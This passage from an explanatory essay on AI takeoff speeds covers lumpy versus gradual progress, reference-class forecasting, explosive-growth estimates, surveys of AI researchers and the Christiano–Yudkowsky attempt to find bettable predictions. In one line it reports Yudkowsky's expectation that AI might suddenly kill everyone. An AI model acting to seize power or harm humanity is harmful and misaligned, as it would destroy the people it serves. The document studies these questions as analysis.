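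Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. Superconductors improved by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a pause while everyone catches up.

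### What language models have shown

Language models' *loss*, a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of text, falls along a fairly predictable curve as developers add compute and data. But their success on a particular task can change much more suddenly. In OpenAI's tests in 2020, the largest version of GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, while a version about a thirteenth of the size got fewer than 10 per cent.

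A larger model can make a jump like this without working in a new way. If a task has twenty steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task only 12 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it will succeed 67 per cent of the time. Similarly, models might become gradually more reliable at AI research for years and then, within a few months, start finishing projects without help.

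Broad measures have been steadier, but their growth has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Using data to September 2026, it later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress became faster but did not keep accelerating. Someone who thinks progress is lumpy could credit the new pace largely to one idea, training models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI previewed its first such model in September 2024. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said performed about as well as OpenAI's, so even if the idea was large, it didn't give OpenAI a long lead.

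Yudkowsky's side can point out that developers train language models with a fairly simple, general method, rather than typing in facts the way Lenat did with Cyc, and that the same model learns to translate, write code and do mathematics. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected an AI to pick up human knowledge from the internet, which is roughly what these models did. Hanson can reply that the models needed an enormous amount of human content to become useful, as he predicted, and that large companies improved them over years while competitors could see their progress.

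Hanson and Yudkowsky each have a point, because the debate used "content" to mean both the knowledge an AI needs and the knowledge engineers have to add by hand. Hanson was right that AI would need vast amounts of what people already knew. But once a simple method can absorb that knowledge, engineers no longer have to add it piece by piece, and the need to do so had been a large part of the reason to expect slow progress. So far, no developer has pulled far ahead of the others, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. This is weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do research without people, since Yudkowsky expected the leap to come after that point.

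Hanson still thought a leap by one project unlikely in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). It would require an advance that is very lumpy, improves abilities broadly, and is kept secret by one project for a long time, and he considered each of these rare. If each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. One reader objected that the first two probably go together, because an AI that could improve itself would also progress quickly. If a broad improvement in ability always came as a lump, the chance of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

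Developers could test lumpiness directly by removing improvements one at a time from a recent model's training method. If three out of a hundred changes accounted for most of the gain, progress would be lumpier than Hanson expects. The existing evidence is mixed even on a small scale. In the nanoGPT speedrun, Muon helped far more than the improvements found with AI, but the record also depended on many other changes.

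The size and length of companies' leads would also be informative. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too high here, because a ten-year jump at the recent pace would be about 150 points on Epoch's index. A model 15 points above the trend would be a year ahead, which could matter a great deal if takeoff lasts only months. If rivals with similar computing power could not match it for a year, that would support Yudkowsky's view, and a second such jump would be much stronger evidence. If AI takes over most AI research and several companies still stay within a few months of one another, Hanson's view would look much stronger, even if all of them were improving extremely fast.

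## Historical base rates against causal models

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about lumpiness partly because they trust different kinds of evidence. Hanson likes to start from the record of similar past cases, which forecasters call the *outside view*. Yudkowsky prefers the *inside view*, working out what the causes in this particular case will do. Ben took the outside view when he judged the extension by others in the street, while Ann took the inside view when she planned this one.

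The outside view works well for ordinary plans. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before. When the researchers asked the students when they had finished similar work in the past, they said 1 day before the deadline.

Base rates are harder to use for forecasting a takeoff because people disagree about which past cases are similar. The cases a forecaster compares an event with are its *reference class*, and every event belongs to many. Advanced AI is a new technology, like electricity, but it might also surpass every existing mind, as the first humans did. Predictions of a takeoff also resemble many earlier, mistaken predictions that the world was about to change completely.

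### One question, three reference classes

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely the world economy is to see *explosive growth* at some point before 2100. Davidson defined this as growth of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current rate.

One possible reference class is the recent history of rich countries, where income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. To represent mainstream opinion, Davidson used a 2018 survey in which experts forecast average growth in income per person until 2100. Their combined forecast was a bell curve centred on 2.06 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. A decade of 30 per cent growth, with 2 per cent in all the remaining years, would raise the average to about 5 per cent. The chance of an average at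 least that high is about 0.4 per cent on the experts' curve.

Even the recent record can support different forecasts. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity grows by 2 per cent every year, it will be 4.4 times as high in 75 years, but if it rises each year by 2 per cent of today's level, it will be only 2.5 times as high.

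Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used the whole of economic history as the reference class, modelling two million years of world output as three *modes* of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. In Hanson's preferred model, industry's doubling time will settle at 6.3 years. Output grew more than a hundred times as fast in each mode as in the one before, so if the next mode brings a similar speed-up, output will double every one to two and a half weeks.

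Hanson estimated when the next growth mode might begin by assuming that the industrial mode would produce as much growth as an earlier mode had. This gave six dates, depending on the earlier mode and the measure used. Two, 1976 and 1996, had already passed. Three of the other four fall between 2067 and 2075 and the last is 2120, which suggests roughly a 75 per cent chance of explosive growth by 2100. A simpler version of the model gives about 50 per cent, partly because one of its possible doubling times is four years, which means growth of only 19 per cent a year. Hanson did not calculate these probabilities himself, and they rest on the assumption that there will be another mode.

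Finally, suppose the reference class is the arrival of a more capable species. Before humans, the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The human population then doubled about 150 times as fast. Hanson warned that brain size and economic output are not directly comparable. But if a more capable species always brings a jump like this, the chance of explosive growth equals the chance that AI will become such a species. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, both the AI experts and the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at about 90 per cent.

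| Reference class | Past cases | Rough chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth in rich countries | About 150 years | Under 1 per cent |
| Growth modes | Two or three transitions | 50–75 per cent, if another mode comes |
| A more capable species | One | About 90 per cent, if powerful AI counts as one |

These figures are illustrations, and few people would adopt any of them unadjusted. The highest figure depends on the fewest cases and needs a separate forecast of AI, which the history of species can't provide. The early human population grew extremely slowly by modern standards, so a more capable species doesn't necessarily change the world within a century of appearing.

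### Whether history can end the argument

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation is similar enough to provide an outside view of when AI will arrive. He thought people tend to choose analogies after they have decided on the answer. Hanson (2005) replied that even the claim that an event is unprecedented has a reference class. We could look at earlier predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and see how they turned out.

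Yudkowsky later called this sort of dispute over which past cases to compare AI with "reference class tennis". One blogger had dismissed an intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson compared it with the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the point when human design was added to evolution. Those comparisons would suggest that people who expect things to continue much as before will look far too cautious.

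His main complaint was that people used the outside view to cut off further argument. We can reasonably ignore a student's explanation of why this essay will be different, because we have many essays by similar students and know how they turned out. But a handful of transitions in the history of life differ too much from one another and from self-improving AI to justify ignoring arguments about how such an AI would work.

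Hanson answered in the comments that he had spent more time on those arguments than most people had. He thought the two views differed in degree. An outside view uses easily observed features that have proved useful in many other cases, while an inside view uses more abstract ideas, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and longer chains of reasoning. He wanted to know how well people had done when they relied on those ideas before. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the conversation.

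A forecast that depends on a long chain of steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If six things must happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six happening is only 26 per cent. Someone who finds every step convincing can easily miss this. However, the outcome may be more likely than 26 per cent if it could also come about in another way. Forecasts of gradual change may also depend on several steps, such as computing power remaining scarce and AI failing to find a way around the shortage.

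Kokotajlo made a different criticism in *Taboo “Outside View”*. He thought people had begun to use “outside view” for many methods besides reference classes, and that the name gave these methods a good reputation they didn't deserve. One was to average several estimates with weights chosen by intuition. He denied that forecasting tournaments had shown this works.

### Davidson's attempt to use both

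Davidson used a causal model to decide which part of history to extrapolate. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent within decades. His colleague David Roodman's model of this acceleration gave 2043 as the median date for explosive growth. But the same model predicted growth of about 7 per cent in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

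Davidson argued that growth used to accelerate because new ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. From about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth became steady. If AI could do people's work, extra output could pay for more AI workers, and the feedback loop would return. On this account, the last century is a good guide to a future without such AI, but the previous ten thousand years are a better guide if it is built.

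The economist Michael Kremer found evidence for the loop by comparing five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. The more people a region had started with, the better its technology was by 1500. The two rankings would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times, though larger regions may also have had other advantages, such as more useful plants and animals. The ancient data on output are also very uncertain, and growth may have been slow and steady until about 1500 and then changed once, with the industrial revolution.

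Davidson also adjusted Roodman's model to allow for the tendency of slow growth to persist, and gave more weight to recent data. The median date moved from 2043 to 2093.

He estimated a 45 per cent chance that AI would be able to do any remote job by 2080. In making this estimate, he gave 70 per cent of the weight to Cotra's model of the computing power required, and divided the rest about equally between expert surveys and a comparison with past technological developments. He then gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75 per cent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 27 per cent. He added about one point for explosive growth without such AI, and rounded the total to 30 per cent. He said he might have given 15 or 60 per cent on another day, and in the main text he claimed only that the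 chance was above 10 per cent.

Most of the 30 per cent therefore comes from judgements about AI and a causal model. History matters mainly because it makes explosive growth harder to dismiss. Someone in 1900 who called 3 per cent growth impossible because it had never happened would have been wrong. But Davidson also took seriously a study by William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of explosive growth in American economic data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests found no movement towards it, and the other two suggested it might arrive around 2100. This made Davidson more doubtful about explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his view of the decades after 2050.

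The two approaches also conflict when a model gives a startling result. GATE, the economic model described earlier, implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the commitments to OpenAI's Stargate project. A historian might take this as a sign that the model is wrong. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* considers whether the world is instead investing far too little. It also warns that adding bottlenecks until a model looks sensible may just produce the answer its builders wanted. Epoch AI's researchers came to expect explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios than before.

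### How training affects which view people prefer

Economists who project growth over a century usually rely on data from after 1900, which are better than earlier data and show steady growth. Many of their models rule out explosive growth by assuming that technology will keep improving at a constant rate. The 2018 survey may have had a similar effect, because it included growth rates for 1900–2000 but no information about the longer acceleration or advanced AI. The historical data in the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues may have done the same. But economics can also lead people toward explosive growth, as it did Davidson, who used standard growth models and changed only how easily machines could replace workers.

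Machine-learning researchers see their systems improve every few months, long before national statistics show any effect, so a causal story about AI may seem more concrete to them than a comparison with farming. Superforecasters have learned from tournaments to start with how often something usually happens and adjust cautiously. 80,000 Hours reports that sceptics in the 2022 tournament tended to expect gradual change, while the more worried experts expected abrupt shifts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, and a follow-up in 2023 investigated why. People who already like base rates may be more likely to take up forecasting, and people who expect rapid change may be more likely to work on AI, so training may not be the cause of the difference.

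### Which approach has done better

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four AI benchmarks.

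| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but faster progress in language models helped produce all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. In 2026 the institute found that the median expert on its newer panel also appeared to underestimate benchmark progress.

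Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. This supports simple outside views, although many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which favours such rules.

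Simple extrapolation has also failed badly. In 1960 three researchers fitted a curve to the history of world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson's models did better in a test that used only data from before 1900. The simpler one predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The model Hanson preferred predicted 22-fold growth.

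People with detailed causal stories have often expected change too soon. Good, for example, forecast an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been slower than in the scenario. But METR's report on Anthropic later showed faster progress than the project's forecasters had expected.

These results don't cleanly test the two approaches, since superforecasters also think about causes and experts also extend trends. They are even weaker evidence about takeoff. Peter, who expects AGI soon but a slow takeoff, would probably have done well on the benchmark questions, while Maria, who expects AGI late but a fast takeoff, would probably have done badly. Their scores would not show which of them is right about what happens after AGI. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost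 no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The answer will test their timelines better than a mathematics exam, but a forecaster could get it right and still be wrong by decades about how long takeoff lasts.

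## What AI researchers say when they are asked

Few tournament questions have so far tested anyone's view of takeoff. A more direct approach is to ask the people who build AI what they expect. Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-authors have asked hundreds of machine-learning researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. Three groups have also interviewed much smaller numbers of researchers at greater length.

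### Three surveys

The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), received 352 replies from researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, a response rate of 21 per cent. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked nearly the same questions and received 738 replies (17 per cent). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that was extended to researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, of whom 2,778 replied (15 per cent).

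Each time, a few hundred of the respondents read a short argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and could make it more than ten times as fast within five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

| Answer | 2016 (232 people) | 2022 (386 people) |
|---|---|---|
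| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |

In 2023, 299 people rated the argument. The median answer was still "about even chance", and a majority again chose that or higher.

The same survey results can be reported as support for the argument or as doubt about it. AI Impacts pointed out that 54 per cent of respondents in 2022 gave the argument at least an even chance. But 46 per cent thought it unlikely, and only 33 per cent thought it likely. The share who thought it likely was 29 per cent in 2016, and with samples this small, the four-point rise could easily be chance.

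Other questions were about what would happen after *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The table gives the median answers.

| Once HLMI exists, the chance that | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster (e.g. tenfold) within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
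| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions, or vastly cheaper, within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The questions in the last two rows come closest to measuring how long takeoff will last. The 2023 medians imply a 10 per cent chance that it takes less than two years and a 40 per cent chance that it takes more than thirty or never happens. In *AI 2027*, getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months. Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. In 2016, the middle half of the answers to the third question ranged from 1 to 25 per cent.

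Researchers' timelines changed much more than their views of takeoff. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. None of the medians in the table changed between 2022 and 2023. After seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, researchers may have concluded that HLMI was closer without learning anything about what would follow it. But people usually give round numbers when asked for a probability, and if a third of them say exactly 20 per cent, many others can change their answers without changing the median.

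### What a "likely" answer means

Someone who calls the argument for an intelligence explosion likely to be correct has said very little about when one will happen. Maria, who doesn't expect AGI until 2060, could answer "quite likely", because the argument only covers what happens once AI does nearly all research. The argument also combines a mild claim, that AI researchers would speed up progress, with a strong one, that progress could become ten times as fast within five years. Someone who accepts the first and doubts the second might still call the argument "broadly correct", especially as the survey presents no counterargument.

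A different problem with the questions about HLMI is that they may start measuring takeoff too late. AI could take over AI research and surpass people at all intellectual work before machines could replace electricians. Most of the takeoff would then be over before the survey's two-year period began.

Respondents seem to expect AI research to be among the last jobs to be automated, whereas forecasters who expect a fast takeoff usually assume it will be among the first. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do four jobs. Depending on where they had studied, respondents put surgeons 31 to 46 years away and AI researchers 80 to 124 years away. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more answers came from computing and mathematics than from any other category. If respondents are right, AI will have spread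 through most of the economy before it can fully automate its own improvement, much as Erdil and Barnett expect. The order in which jobs are automated may matter more to the disagreement about takeoff than respondents' answers about an intelligence explosion, which take the automation of research as given.

The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected AI to replace AI researchers earlier than respondents in 2016 had. They expected it to take longer to replace people in the other three jobs they were asked about, including surgery.

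### How the wording changes the answer

A *framing effect* occurs when people answer the same question differently depending on how it is asked. The surveys tested for this by randomly splitting respondents into two groups. One group estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Someone with a settled forecast should give matching answers to both versions. In 2023, however, answers to the first version implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 34 years, while answers to the second implied the same chance within 17 years.

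The questions about what follows HLMI used only the first version, with periods of two and thirty years. This version tends to produce later dates, so respondents might have described a shorter takeoff if the question had been how many years it would last.

Other changes of wording had larger effects. In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task in 24 years but every occupation in 93, a wider gap than in the latest survey. Grace and colleagues also asked what fraction of the way to human-level performance researchers' own fields had come since they started working in them. Extrapolating from the answers gave an estimate of 19 years. They consider such differences evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

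Some people have also long suspected that experts put AI about the same number of years away whenever they are asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reported an earlier poll, noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead. The 2023 survey's figure of 24 years fits this pattern, but the 45 years from the 2016 survey and the 37 from 2022 do not.

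Low response rates may matter less than they seem. The invitations did not reveal the survey's subject, so people with strong views about AI had no special reason to open it. In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of people who didn't reply and found the two groups broadly similar, though respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations. The comparison cannot show whether the two groups held the same opinions.

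### Having ideas and carrying them out

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how much of their own work AI would take over in the next five years. Two expected that they would describe an experiment in ordinary language and AI would write and run the code, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only better coding assistants, with a modest effect on research. The other four expected AI to be a real help but to take over few tasks completely.

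All eight thought that coding and debugging would drive automation, so they disagreed mostly about when AI would be good enough. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research with little supervision in August 2026. That is closer to the two optimists' expectations than to the two pessimists', but Anthropic was measuring its own work.

Owen showed the eight researchers two sample tasks, one of which was to replace part of a model with a more efficient version and test the result. One researcher said that AI capable of such work would automate 60 per cent of his or her time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Automating 60 per cent of the work could make a project go two and a half times as fast, but only if the researcher never had to wait for chips or for an experiment to finish.

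The remaining work may be the hardest to automate. In the full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), researchers said that choosing a research direction takes little time but determines whether a project succeeds. They thought that choosing a direction and interpreting results required deeper reasoning than writing or debugging code.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with research ideas and executing them. Both optimists and sceptics made this distinction, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate than execution. Two said that AI can already produce plenty of ideas but can't tell which are good. A PhD student said this skill might be hard to learn because most research ideas are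 mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while a model trained on past research tends to learn what is typical.

Suppose one idea in 100 improves a model, and a company has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month. It will find one improvement a month, no matter how many ideas AI produces or how quickly it writes the code. If AI learned to reject the worst 90 of every 100 ideas without testing them, the company could find ten improvements a month with the same chips. Someone who says AI lacks research taste and someone who says compute will run short may therefore be worried about the same thing.

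Claude Mythos Preview has competed successfully with human researchers at deciding what to do next, which suggests that AI's judgement is improving. But choosing the next step in a project someone else started is easier than choosing the project.

### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is based on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each person at their company had been replaced by 30 AI copies, each as skilled as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

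The researchers then estimated how quickly the company could make several years' worth of normal progress.

| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take | Speed-up | Effect on experiments if none had bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times as fast |
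| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, falling to about 3 | 2 to 5 times as fast |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times, rising to between 5 and 10 | 5% faster |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. The averages don't show that researchers disagreed about whether progress would keep accelerating. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months and the next seven years' worth to take around three years, so the pace would fall from ten times the normal rate to about twice. Researcher 5 expected the first three years' worth to take a year and the next seven to take at most one more, so the pace would rise from three times the normal rate to at least seven, which looks like the start of an explosion. Neither researcher was confident.

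Most of the five researchers named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main bottleneck. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not help enormously. Another said that some methods fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training with human feedback might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4. A third emphasised that robotics and biology need data from the physical world, which would arrive very slowly compared with the thinking available. This researcher thought the best use of that thinking might be finding ways to get this data faster.

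The researchers also suggested ways AI could do more with the same chips. It could avoid misguided experiments, stop unpromising ones early and read the whole research literature. Small experiments would benefit most, because researchers usually spend more on writing the code for them than on running them. The five disagreed about how much this would help. Researcher 3 thought a project could go 10 to 100 times as fast if AI allocated people and chips better, while Researcher 5 expected a gain of 5 per cent from the same change.

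These estimates amount to guesses about the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. In the production function given earlier, with equal weights, multiplying labour by 900 doubles research output if the elasticity is 0.5 and raises it twentyfold if the elasticity is about 0.93. The range of 2 to 20 therefore implies an elasticity below 1. This translation is rough because compute also grows in Forethought's scenario.

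The researchers seem to have estimated the overall speed-up by intuition rather than by calculating it from their estimates for individual improvements. Researcher 5 put numbers on four improvements that would together make work 40 to 50 per cent faster, yet expected progress to be at least three times as fast. Researcher 3 put numbers on four improvements that multiply to at least 400-fold, yet expected a twentyfold speed-up. These answers aren't necessarily contradictory, because the lists were incomplete and some of the gains applied only to experiments.

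The scenario also leaves out much of what makes an intelligence explosion possible. The copies are only as able as the people they replace, and the interviewers did not say whether better AI would later replace the copies, so a researcher could reasonably have estimated only the effect of a single, very large increase in staff. If each improvement in AI also produced better researchers, progress could be faster than any of the five suggested.

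### Serious risk without fast takeoff

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits, so at least 11 of the 20 who named the risk also had these doubts. They often worried that automated research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner, or that laws and institutions would fall behind, both of which could happen without superintelligence within a year.

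The definitions could also have made researchers appear to agree when they didn't. The interviewers counted any system that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, a much lower bar than replacing researchers. They described an intelligence explosion as each generation of AI improving the next faster than before, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". But improvement that keeps getting faster would be steeper than exponential, so two researchers could both expect an explosion on this definition while expecting very different growth curves.

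Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some of the 11 interviewees who discussed compute thought companies could overcome the shortage by building more, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth. The number who mentioned compute therefore doesn't show how many think it will prevent an explosion.

Most staff at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. One company researcher said that people there had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Academics described a culture in which criticism is rewarded and people remember the field's broken promises. Companies may also attract people who already believe in rapid progress. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student,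 and one researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through workshops and personal contacts. They tried to include dissenters, but most interviewees had probably thought about the subject more than a typical AI researcher. The counts are also uncertain, so the reasons people gave are more useful than the totals. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts into categories for the charts. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, but in the chart on the same subject, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this.

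### Where researchers' experience runs out

Researchers know a lot about what slows down their own projects, but forecasts of takeoff depend on conditions that none of them has seen. In 2022, AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much research effort. The median answer was 25 per cent less. When they were asked to imagine instead that the cost of computing had fallen fivefold rather than twentyfold, the median answer was 60 per cent less.

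Even if the first answer is accurate, we can infer almost nothing from it about a workforce of AI researchers. The table shows research output under the same production function, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Research labour | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if the elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Twice as much | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 |
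| 900 times as much | 2 | 30 |

The two models differ by only a few per cent when a team doubles in size, so a researcher who has seen that happen could hardly tell them apart. With 900 times the labour they differ fifteenfold, but nobody has worked in such a company. Surveying 2,778 people instead of five makes the median more precise, but none of them has that experience. A tenfold increase would be more informative, because it is large enough to tell the models apart and staff at AI companies may soon be able to describe one from experience.

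## Predictions that differ before human-level AI, and the bets made on them

Takeoff may already have begun by the time staff at AI companies can say what ten times as much research labour achieves. To test views of takeoff earlier, forecasters need a question about the years before takeoff that people with different views answer differently. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of September 2021 looking for one. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes their debate as a successor to the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky, with Christiano now carrying "the gradualist torch".

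### The search for a disagreement

Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period before it doubles in a single year, so he thought nobody should be able to build anything powerful enough to cause a four-year doubling until such a doubling is at least under way. His example was fully automated factories that build more of themselves within a year. He expected Yudkowsky to find this prediction too obvious to bet on. He also thought some smaller jumps were very unlikely. He would be astonished if someone spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year, though he wouldn't be surprised if an industry that had spent $1 billion a year on a technology for some time saw its profits go from nothing to $1 billion a year.

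Yudkowsky's view rules out much less. In his exchange with Christiano a week earlier, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. When Christiano asked him for predictions about the years before that, he replied, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days".

Cotra, who took part in the conversation, didn't think this could be the whole answer. She argued that Yudkowsky was more confident than Christiano that powerful AI would come soon, so he should expect at least some events before 2030 that Christiano did not. Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that the time between an AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best people at it would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was keen to bet and asked him to choose a field. But Yudkowsky worried that somebody would collect the past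 intervals and find that they were shrinking, and that Christiano would then extend the trend and make the same prediction.

They had similar trouble with commercial products. Yudkowsky guessed that a model the size of GPT-3 could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if someone found the right way to train it, but he wouldn't say when. Christiano didn't find this surprising. They came closer to disagreeing about romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky had the impression that the chatbots would earn $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely on ordinary roads. But he thought self-driving cars might earn $10 billion in some restricted setting first, so both could be right.

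Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept citing surprises such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as evidence against his way of reasoning. He argued that the past couldn't favour either of them if they would both have made the same forecasts. Yudkowsky admitted that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol and that he hadn't disagreed at the time. He couldn't have said in 2015 that Go would be the trend to break, but he expected some trends to break and people to decide afterwards that they could have seen it coming.

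This suggests betting on many trends at once, an approach Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed, so that neither has to predict which trends will break. Suppose they choose 20 trends, and Christiano gives each a 5 per cent chance of breaking sharply upwards within five years, while Yudkowsky gives each 15 per cent. Exactly four breaks would be about 14 times as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's, while exactly one would be almost three times as likely on Christiano's. This calculation assumes that the trends break independently, but one advance in language models could break several. They never agreed on a list of trends or on any odds. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano would offer only the odds a superforecaster would, which Yudkowsky would have no reason to bet against.

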